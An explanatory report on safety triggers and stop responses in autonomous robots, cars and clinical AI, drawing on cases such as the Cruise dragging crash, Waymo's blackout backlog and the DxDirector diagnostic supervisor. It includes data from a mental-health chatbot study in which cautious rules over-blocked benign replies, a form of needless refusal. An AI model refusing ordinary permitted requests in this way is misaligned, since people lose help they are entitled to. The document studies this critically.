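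Some hospitals also let families call the emergency team. Brady, Zix and colleagues (2015) studied an American children's hospital where families made 83 calls in six years, about 3% of the total. About 24% of these calls led to a transfer to intensive care, compared with 60% of clinicians' calls. Families' calls were less specific, but there were too few of them to overload the team. In 2024, England's health service began to introduce Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff request an independent review. It followed the death of 13-year-old Martha Mills from sepsis after staff had not acted on her parents' concerns. NHS England counted nearly 5,000 calls in the first ten months of reporting, about seven in ten of them from families, and said that more than 200 had led to potentially life-saving treatment.

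A catch-all trigger based on concern for the patient works only if someone is present who might become concerned. An autonomous system that sees patients with no staff present has no such trigger unless its designers add one, such as a button that calls a person without requiring a reason.

### Eligibility limits and red flags in AI systems

One option is to keep difficult cases away from the system. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina and decides, without a clinician interpreting them, whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels). It isn't for people who have already been diagnosed with retinopathy, who have lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, who have had laser treatment or injections in the eye, or who are pregnant. These limits are triggers that clinic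 staff must apply before taking a photograph. Most depend on what the patient says, because the photograph doesn't show whether she is pregnant or has recently seen floaters.

After the photograph, the system can also refuse to give a result. In the pivotal trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), it gave one for 819 of the 852 participants whose photographs human experts could grade, or 96%. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%. Conditions in ordinary clinics can be much worse. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed a Google system for the same disease in Thailand, where nurses often worked in rooms they could not darken. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients with a rejected image were referred to a specialist, sometimes a long journey away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong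 in the image. The two percentages describe different systems, and one counts participants while the other counts images, but the Thai figure shows how much the burden of an image-quality trigger depends on where the photographs are taken.

A system with a broader task needs triggers that operate while it works. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that conducts a diagnosis from the patient's first vague complaint and has physicians carry out examinations and tests. A second language model, GPT-4o, monitors it using a set of high-risk rules. The researchers compiled the rules from the policies of leading Chinese hospitals, and medical specialists reviewed them. The rules cover unstable vital signs, critical test results, emergencies such as stroke and sepsis, legal and safety concerns such as suicidal plans or signs of abuse, and actions outside the system's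 scope.

At each step, a ranking program selects the ten rules closest to the current information, and the supervisor decides whether the situation is "red". If it is, the diagnostic model stops ordering or interpreting tests. The physician receives a card with the chief complaint, the latest facts, and the matched rules with their thresholds. The model does nothing more until the physician acknowledges the card.

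Xu and colleagues tested the supervisor on 500 cases from their datasets, altered to include dangers such as an alarming laboratory result. It caught 98.59% of the red cases, and 92.47% of its alarms were correct. Inserted dangers may be easier to recognise than those in an ordinary record, and the precision would fall in a clinic where red cases are rarer. In a separate test, the supervisor flagged all ten real emergency patients, but ten is too few to rule out a true miss rate of about one in four. Because every patient was critically ill, the test also couldn't measure false stops.

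### Turning clinical judgement into checkable rules

DxDirector's designers can start from hospital policies, but designers of chatbots that discuss mental health have less to copy. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both on the research team, correct and finalise four checks on a chatbot's replies.

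| Check | Fires when | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The user is in crisis or the context is self-harm, and the reply doesn't contain 988 or 911 (the US crisis and emergency numbers) | Block the reply and give crisis resources |
| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Add a line suggesting one |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Block the reply |
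| Reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numerical target or affirms the behaviour | Block the reply |

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, first answers sixteen factual questions about the user's message and the reply, such as whether the message mentions a lethal means. A text search then overrides its answer on whether 988 or 911 appears. Fixed rules turn the sixteen answers into an outcome. The researchers used a solver to prove seven properties of the rules and enumerated all 393,216 valid combinations of answers. Like the proofs for robots, these checks show that the rules are consistent, but not that the answers fed into them are correct.

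To find out whether the clinicians meant the same thing by their own criteria, the researchers had both rate a pilot set of 19 messages independently. On whether the crisis-resources check was relevant, they agreed on 15, or 79%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement here, so κ is roughly (0.79 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or 0.51 (0.513 before rounding). This was the lowest κ of the four checks in the pilot. All four disagreements came from two questions of definition. One was whether "harm to self" includes nonsuicidal self-injury, such as cutting without a wish to die.

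One of the clinicians settled the matter by ruling in writing that a conversation about self-harm should prompt crisis resources even when nothing else indicates a crisis, but that one about disordered eating should not do so by itself. The researchers added this to the rule and applied it to 294 conversations. Using the facts the model had already extracted, the ruling changed 5 outcomes, all from passing the reply to blocking it. The researchers had also reworded the questions they used to extract facts, and with the newly extracted facts the same ruling changed 42 outcomes. Rewording the questions thus had a much larger effect than the clinician's ruling appeared to have at first.

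The researchers also gave the complete rule text to the same language model and used it to judge each conversation directly. In 36 conversations where the self-harm context was the only reason for the crisis check to fire, the model did not apply the check. It may have failed to apply the new clause, or it may have classified the conversations as not being about self-harm. Nobody can tell which, because the model gives a verdict without first recording its findings on the facts.

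There is evidence for both explanations. Of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, the judge marked 55 as still needing a crisis resource, although the same model recognised the resource in 54 of those when asked separately. So it did not reliably apply the rules to facts it could identify. But comparison with the clinicians' labels suggests that the fact extractor found self-harm too often. Of 81 replies that clinicians labelled acceptable on this check, the fixed rules wrongly flagged 39 and the judge 23. Each method missed 2 of the 13 unacceptable ones. The fixed rules let a reviewer trace an error to a particular fact or rule, but on these numbers they were not the safer option. Both results concern one model from 2024, and a newer one might follow the text more closely.

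Much of the caution came from a rule that the clinicians did not originally choose, which set any fact the model could not determine to its more dangerous value. Lyu and colleagues measured the rule's effect on 500 further prompts from a benchmark of health questions that tests for needless refusals. The revised system blocked 80 replies, compared with 30 before the revision, added a referral to 364, and left 56 unchanged. It would have blocked 24 if undetermined facts had counted as harmless. If each undetermined fact had gone to a person, 431 conversations would have needed human review, a volume likely to produce alarm fatigue. The clinicians saw these results and kept the cautious setting, though there is no evidence on whether it catches any crisis that the alternatives would miss. The researchers consider the system unready for use.

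Keyword rules can be just as broad. Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, screened 139 machine-written summaries of Korean counselling sessions for signs such as omitted risks and unsupported or overly medical language. At least one rule fired in 127 of them. Nobody checked how many of these contained a real error, so the figure measures only the workload the rules would create.

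### Drawing triggers from work as it is done

Clinicians who write criteria in a meeting may describe the procedure as it appears on paper. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project examined a task that is more complicated in practice, the infusion of drugs into a vein in intensive care. The project investigated what assurance patients, staff and regulators would need before a highly automated pump took over some decisions, and whether existing safety methods could provide it. The project's guidance, *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, describes a difficulty in which designers want a precise description of the setting, but people and devices on a ward keep adapting to one another and to the patient. As part of this work, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) mapped infusion with the Functional Resonance Analysis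 Method, which records how each activity varies in practice and how that variation affects the others.

Suppose a pump adjusts a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and its triggers come from the written procedure. It alerts a nurse when the syringe is nearly empty, the line is blocked or blood pressure leaves a set range. When nurses turn a patient in bed, the pressure may dip for a minute and recover. Nurses expect this and watch for it, but the pump would raise an alarm or increase the dose. Someone who had observed the work would add a "patient being moved" state, or have the pump wait while a nurse is at the bedside. They might also find that nurses prepare the next syringe well before the current one runs low, so the low-syringe trigger comes too late to be useful on a busy shift.

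Observation also reveals tasks that no procedure mentions. Sujan, a human factors specialist, points out that a nurse who checks an infusion pump also finds out how the patient really feels. If the pump no longer needs checking, the nurse has one less reason to visit the bedside and may never develop a concern that would have led to a call. By eliminating the check, the designers would unknowingly remove a catch-all trigger.

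### Facts that someone has to ask for

Many clinical triggers depend on information that someone has to collect, whereas a delivery robot's distance sensor produces a reading many times a second whether or not anyone is in danger. A high potassium level with changes on the heart tracing is a red flag for DxDirector's supervisor, but only after someone has taken blood and recorded the tracing. A patient's suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or allergy may never enter the record unless somebody asks. The escalation rules in Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals also depend on what patients report.

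The designers of a clinical system have to specify which questions it must ask as well as which answers should stop it. DxDirector's training discouraged it from asking questions. A correct diagnosis earned the model a reward of 10 divided by the number of times it had asked physicians for help, and a wrong one earned nothing. A correct diagnosis after two requests earned 5 and one after five requests earned 2, so the model learned to order few tests. The supervisor can't match a rule to a result that the model never requested. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes that a system must request a relevant input if that input is missing and the system is too uncertain. Each hospital or unit would set its own threshold. The proposal is conceptual, and it covers only inputs that designers have already listed as relevant.

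Many clinical triggers can only be checked against another judgement, whereas robot engineers can usually check afterwards whether the machine touched someone. In the chatbot study, both clinicians rated 94 of the same messages and gave the same severity level to 59. They differed in some respect on 52, and for those the researchers used the more experienced clinician's labels. By that clinician's labels, 18 messages were relevant to the crisis check, compared with 26 by the other's. The choice of labels also changes the measured safety of the same software. The language-model judge missed 2 of 13 unacceptable replies by the more experienced clinician's labels and 1 of 18 by the other's.

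## What should happen when a trigger fires?

A trigger can fire for a good reason and still lead to harm, because the response has its own risks. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and released the firm's report together with a technical analysis of the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents.

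### The Cruise collision

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 ft (6.6 m) ahead of it |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, and drags her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
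| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

According to the technical analysis, the car would have avoided contact altogether if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. It then dragged her because the software, after correctly detecting a collision, misclassified it as a side impact and pulled the car out of traffic. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact. Cruise had also faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

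The trigger that ended the dragging was for faults in the car's ability to move, not for pedestrians. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made the left front wheel spin, and the software treated the slip as such a fault. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 ft (30 m). The technical analysis says that this fault triggers an "immediate stop", but the car slowed gradually and took another three seconds to stop.

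Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging entirely. Staff were connected within five seconds, so the wait might have been short. A car that stays put after a scraped door blocks a lane for a while, but pulling over with a person underneath can kill her. When a response depends on a diagnosis that may be wrong, the default should be the response that does the least damage if the diagnosis is wrong. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its recall notice, which the American road-safety regulator NHTSA quoted when it closed its investigation, described the defect as pulling over after some collisions when the car should have stayed still.

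### Stop categories

For most machines, the basic response is to stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors is cut at once | Nothing controls the motion except mechanical brakes, if there are any |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power is cut | The controller must work until the machine is still |
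| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | The controller must go on working for as long as the stop lasts |

A category 0 stop is useful when the controller may be faulty. It would suit the delivery robot in a level corridor, but on a ramp the robot could roll away unless its brakes engage when it loses power. A category 2 stop would hold the robot on the ramp and let it restart quickly, as long as the software holding it there is reliable. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots after deployment, therefore bases the choice of category on risk assessment and sets no default.

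A person normally starts an *emergency stop*, for example by pressing a red button. Under the standards, it must be category 0 or 1, and the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. A *protective stop* is part of the machine's normal safeguarding, and a sensor usually starts it. It can be any category, and the machine may be allowed to resume once the hazard has gone. The delivery robot's stop at 1.0 m is a protective stop. If its designers used an emergency stop instead, someone would have to walk over and reset the robot every time a patient crossed the corridor. It would also be a mistake to leave out the distance sensor because the robot has a red button. Eide and Holt cite ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, which forbids using emergency stops as a substitute for safeguarding.

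### When cutting the power causes the harm

The stop categories suit machines that stay where they are when they lose power. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop makes it fall, possibly onto the person whose approach caused the stop. To stop safely, it needs enough power to step into a stable stance, kneel or sit. The humanoid that Bajrami and colleagues described has to sit down when its battery falls below 15%, while it still has the energy to do so. In 2025 a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers industrial robots, so even the finished version would not be written for a humanoid on a hospital ward.

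Suppose a surgical robot is gripping a blood vessel when a sensor fails. If the power goes off, the jaws may loosen and the vessel may bleed. If the arm locks in place, the grip holds, but the patient's breathing moves the tissue against a rigid instrument. A better response is to refuse new movements, keep the grip and the camera picture, and tell the surgeon what has failed. The team also needs a way to open the jaws and withdraw the instrument by hand, in case the robot does not recover.

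Robots that carry a patient's weight are similar. MammoBot's arms support people who cannot hold themselves up, so an arm that went limp would drop the patient. Many robot arms have brakes that engage when the power fails, which prevents the drop but may leave someone who has fainted held between two rigid arms. Eide and Holt discuss a robot that is moving a patient from bed to wheelchair. They separate withdrawing the robot's permission to continue the task from physically stopping it, and propose a sequence for doing so:

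1. The robot enters a restricted fallback mode.
2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum needed.
3. It completes the current action up to a safe intermediate point, such as returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It requests a qualified operator and reports its state and the trigger that fired.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop.

Some triggers, such as a collision or excessive force, may bypass the sequence and cut the power at once. But excessive force on a patient's arm may be a reason to release the patient slowly, so this exception needs care. The sequence is a proposal from a company, Wybe Labs, and Eide and Holt have not tested it or set time limits for the steps. Its third step also assumes that the robot can still move reliably, which may not be true after a fault. Other systems hand control to a person without any physical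 stop, as when an automated insulin system reverts to manual dosing.

### Stopped is not the same as safe

The standard SAE J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition sets no limit on the risk that remains. Brettin and colleagues contrast this condition with a *safe state*, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk.

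Suppose a car loses a sensor and its only options are to stop in its lane, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash, or to creep to the hard shoulder, with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000, the shoulder is the better choice but still not a safe state. The designers could have prevented this by keeping the car off roads where its best available stop is too dangerous.

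Brettin and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for cars that a remote operator can drive. The operator may drive the car only where a separate on-board system could bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition if the radio link failed. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the second driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, stopping this way could be unsafe.

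Article 14 of the EU AI Act also refers to a safe state. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Eide and Holt conclude that the Act does not demand immediate deactivation in all circumstances. The Act does not specify what a safe state is for a walking robot or a patient hoist, so a provider that fits a stop button still has to work out what the button should do.

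These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

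### Handing the decision to a person

Escalating to a person is often the best response when the system cannot determine which stop is right. But the person needs enough time to act, and the system has to remain in an acceptable state while it waits. Cruise met neither requirement, because the car was already moving when its remote staff connected. Eide and Holt propose that the permission for each deployment specify the longest acceptable delay, the qualifications of the person who takes over, and what the robot does if no such person is available.

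The person also needs the facts, and the Cruise case shows how easily they get lost. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent its remote assistance centre a three-second video that covered only the collision. A 14-second video sent about three minutes later also left out the dragging. The remote staff had seen and heard what was happening through the live connection, but about 20 minutes after the crash Cruise's incident team classified it as minor, relying on the centre's description. The company's crisis team did not receive a message that clearly described the dragging until more than six hours after the crash. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, and a bystander made the call. An escalation message should therefore state both what set off the trigger and what the system did afterwards. DxDirector's card for physicians shows the matched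 rules and latest findings, so it covers only what set off the trigger.

A person who understands the problem may also lack the authority to solve it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses remote agents who advise its cars without steering them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. This limits the damage an agent can do over a poor connection, but a request that reaches an ordinary agent may need a second handover before the car moves. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A ward nurse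 who is allowed to silence a robot's alarm but not to cancel its task would not have that authority.

### When many triggers fire at once

Even a well-informed person with full authority can handle only so many calls. Suppose a hospital's delivery robots call a single technician whenever they are lost. If λ calls arrive per minute, each takes h minutes to handle and c people answer them, the staff can keep up only if

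λh < c.

One technician who spends three minutes on each call can handle at most 20 calls an hour. Waits become long well below that rate because calls arrive at uneven intervals. In the standard single-server queue model, which assumes random arrivals and randomly varying handling times, the average wait before she answers is ρh/(1 − ρ), where h is the average handling time, λ is the average arrival rate, and ρ = λh is the share of her time spent on calls.

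| Calls per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait adds to r, the lead time the response needs, so an escalation that works at 10 calls an hour may come too late at 18.

The model also assumes that the robots' calls are independent. If a power cut turns off the corridor lights and 30 robots lose their position at once, then at three minutes per call the last one waits 87 minutes for an answer. Two extra technicians would cut this to 27 minutes. If the technician could give the whole fleet one instruction, such as to park against the nearest wall, she could handle all 30 robots in a single call.

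On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that the surge began at about 5 p.m. and that the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

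The filing lists 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., with 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Not all of the stops involved traffic lights, and some were probably ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. It also reports at least 63 instances in which people had to retrieve cars manually.

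*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, describes the consequences for the emergency services. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

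Waiting for confirmation was a cautious response for the car that requested it, and it is also what Koopman wanted from the Cruise car. Staying put after hitting someone protects that person from further injury, although it delays traffic, but a hundred cars stopped at dark junctions can block one another and keep an ambulance from reaching a patient none of them has detected. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, freeing one car may require moving others first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

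More agents would have helped, but it is hard to say how many. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February, or one for every 43, but gave no figure for the night of the power cut. SFCTA reports that the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a public hearing in March. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure appeared to be in operational management, not the cars' software. If so, the company needed a fleet-wide trigger that fired when requests began to pile up.

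Waymo has since added one, which alerts staff to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. This saves time by removing a human check during an emergency. Whether it is safe depends on how often the agents' answers had differed from what the cars would have done anyway, a figure the filing does not include. Waymo told the hearing that it had also introduced a form of triage for operational problems and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. The city wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to rehearse them with the fire service and other agencies.

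## Can a trigger set be complete, and how is it kept so?

Many triggers are added to a set only after a failure. Waymo, for example, added its alert for a surge in requests after a power cut had stranded its cars. A set can be incomplete for four reasons.

| Reason | Robot example | Healthcare example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the hazard | A delivery robot catches a drip tube that hangs across its path | A system that renews prescriptions never asks whether the patient shares her tablets with her husband |
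| The hazard is on the list, but the sensors cannot see it | A child runs out from behind a parked car | Carbon monoxide starves a patient of oxygen while an ordinary fingertip sensor shows a normal reading |
| Two harmless conditions combine | A car stops for a school bus, and a rule against blocking buses then moves it on | A patient on the cholesterol drug simvastatin gets the antibiotic clarithromycin, which can raise simvastatin to a level that damages muscle |
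| The setting changed | Smoother flooring lengthens a robot's stopping distance from 0.8 m to 1.0 m | A laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in mg/dL instead of µmol/L, and an alarm set at 177 never fires again |

How to fix an incomplete trigger set depends on why it is incomplete. If a hazard is unlisted, someone has to find it through analysis, simulation or an incident. To catch problems that arise from combinations, the designers have to examine their conditions and rules together. They also have to keep watching for changes in the setting after installation.

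When something hides a hazard from the sensors, a better sensor may not help. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near her school. She suffered minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact. No trigger based on detecting the child could have fired much earlier. The designers could make the blind spot the trigger, so that the car slows down whenever parked vehicles hide the pavement near a school at drop-off time.

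### ISO 21448 and its four areas

Any of these gaps can cause harm even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or abilities fall short. Engineers call this subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) number as follows in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*.

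| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Developers assess the risk in area 2 and reduce it by changing the system. For area 3, they have to show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A team could shrink area 3 considerably by discovering a hundred ways for a robot to scrape a skirting board, while the drip tube hazard remained undiscovered.

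The standard uses *triggering condition* to mean a circumstance that provokes hazardous behaviour, such as a low sun that blinds a camera, whereas a trigger is a condition that forces a response. Designers can turn a triggering condition into a trigger if the system can observe the circumstance, or something that reveals it, and if a useful response exists.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, worked through this for a mobile robot whose emergency brake relies on four lidar sensors. The brake comes on when an obstacle is closer than

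d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b,

where v is the robot's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it could accelerate before it responds, and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², d comes to about 40 m. The researchers then added bad weather to a scenario that had assumed clear skies and dry asphalt.

Heavy rain lengthens the braking distance. If it cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the robot needs 46 m to stop, and if it still brakes at 40 m it can hit the obstacle at about 26 km/h. The researchers suggest that the robot should detect rain and adjust the formula, so this triggering condition changes the threshold of an existing trigger. Heavy snow may shorten the lidar's range until the robot detects an obstacle too late. The researchers suggest adding radar, but without it the designers could write a new trigger that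 slows or stops the robot when the lidar's range falls below the braking distance. In heavy fog, the lidar may register droplets as an object, making the robot brake unnecessarily. Another stop rule would not help, and the researchers recommend better detection software and additional sensors. The analysis is a desk exercise on one function with a stationary obstacle, so it identifies these effects but does not measure their size.

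Triggering conditions also combine. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, describe test software that treats heavy snow at night as heavy snow plus night-time. Where both conditions limit the same quantity, the software applies the stricter limit, so it uses the night-time light level. This is a sensible way to merge limits, but someone still has to identify the effects that arise only when the conditions occur together, such as headlights reflecting off the flakes.

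### What systems-theoretic process analysis finds

ISO 21448 suggests systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as one way to look for triggering conditions, and the mammography researchers also used this method. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied it to a driverless car and counted what each step produced.

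1. They started from one hazard, in which the car comes too close to a pedestrian.
2. They drew the *control structure*, a diagram of which controllers command which parts of the car and what information comes back.
3. They named two behaviours that lead to the hazard. The car fails to brake to a standstill for someone in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby.
4. For each command in the diagram, they asked what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short. This gave 14 unsafe control actions, of which they set aside two that involved remote operators.
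5. They worked out how each of the other 12 could come about, which gave 103 loss scenarios. In 55 of them the cause could be a limitation of the system, and most of the rest were hardware or communication faults.
6. They linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions in the car's surroundings.

In one chain, a low sun blinds the sensors, the perception software supplies wrong information, and the car reacts too late to a person in front of it. Some triggering conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggering conditions. A good trigger for one common condition can therefore protect against many scenarios. The total of 18 reflects the chosen level of detail, since the researchers grouped kinds of weather that the standard lists separately. Even so, checking those 18 in pairs would mean 153 combinations for a single hazard, and checking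 them in threes would add another 816.

Graubohm and colleagues point out that analysts must supply the hazards at the start of STPA, although several publications present the method as a way of identifying them. They also warn that if analysts forget a behaviour at step 3, they miss all its scenarios too. For example, neither of the two behaviours in their own study clearly covers a car that has already stopped and then drives off with a person underneath, as Cruise's robotaxi did about seven months after the study came out. The researchers leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough.

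There is little evidence that STPA finds more than older methods do. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The two methods gave similar results. One group's study of one system can't settle which method is better for a hospital robot, but it gives designers a reason not to treat a finished STPA as proof that the list is complete.

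### Is completeness possible in an open world?

According to one argument, no method could ever finish the list. People can bring anything into a street or a hospital ward, and Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues call the number of triggering conditions in the real world infinite. A single missing item proves a list incomplete, but nobody could confirm that a list was complete. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios for automated driving. No automated method covered everything that probably matters on real roads. The missing items included gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes and a dead bulb in a traffic light. The reviewers found these gaps from their own knowledge of roads, so there could be others that no expert would think of.

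Defenders of completeness claims reply that developers can restrict the system to a bounded domain, cover that instead of the whole world, and accept a small residual risk from whatever they missed. ISO 21448 takes this approach, and Birkemeyer and colleagues agree that covering such a domain is possible.

A finite set of triggers can cover an unlimited number of scenarios if every scenario changes a variable that the system observes. No list of causes can be complete in an open world, but a trigger does not have to be tied to a cause. A delivery robot that stops for any object within 0.8 m will stop for a dropped teddy bear, although nobody listed teddy bears. A limit on blood pressure catches bleeding, sepsis and drug errors. These triggers leave less time to act, because a variable close to the harm changes late. A trigger on the cause, such as a drug interaction, can fire days before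 the patient feels anything. Designers need both kinds, plus a catch-all trigger, such as staff worry, for harm that passes through no measured variable.

The reply has two weak points. First, some domains are hard to bound. A fence can keep people out of a robotised warehouse, but a ward can't keep out visitors, balloons and wet umbrellas, and a written description of the ward includes only what its writers thought of. Second, the claim that a bounded domain can be covered is hard to check because ISO 21448 provides no measure of coverage.

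The other is the residual risk, which somebody has to measure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, in which the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and cause 100,000 such collisions, the limit is one needless braking in 6 million km. This is strict in one respect, since most needless braking causes no collision. Showing that a system meets the limit takes a great deal of driving, and for more highly automated cars the same reasoning requires more driving than is feasible. The researchers examined proposals for reducing the effort and found none that could fully replace road tests. A hospital would first need a benchmark, such as how often porters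 with trolleys injure patients, and it may never have counted those injuries.

So the reply holds where walls enforce the boundary and someone has measured the residual risk. On a ward, a manufacturer can honestly claim at most that its trigger set is complete for a stated list and that it is making a serious effort to extend that list.

### Searching for hazards nobody listed

Simulation is one way to extend a trigger set. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed methods for generating scenarios and sorted them by how each sets a scenario's details. Some methods reconstruct recorded traffic, which makes the scenarios realistic but limits them to what was recorded. Others combine elements systematically, or search for the values that make the system perform worst. Searching for the worst performance finds hazardous scenarios efficiently but can keep returning to the same weakness, so the reviewers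 recommend combining it with methods that explore more widely.

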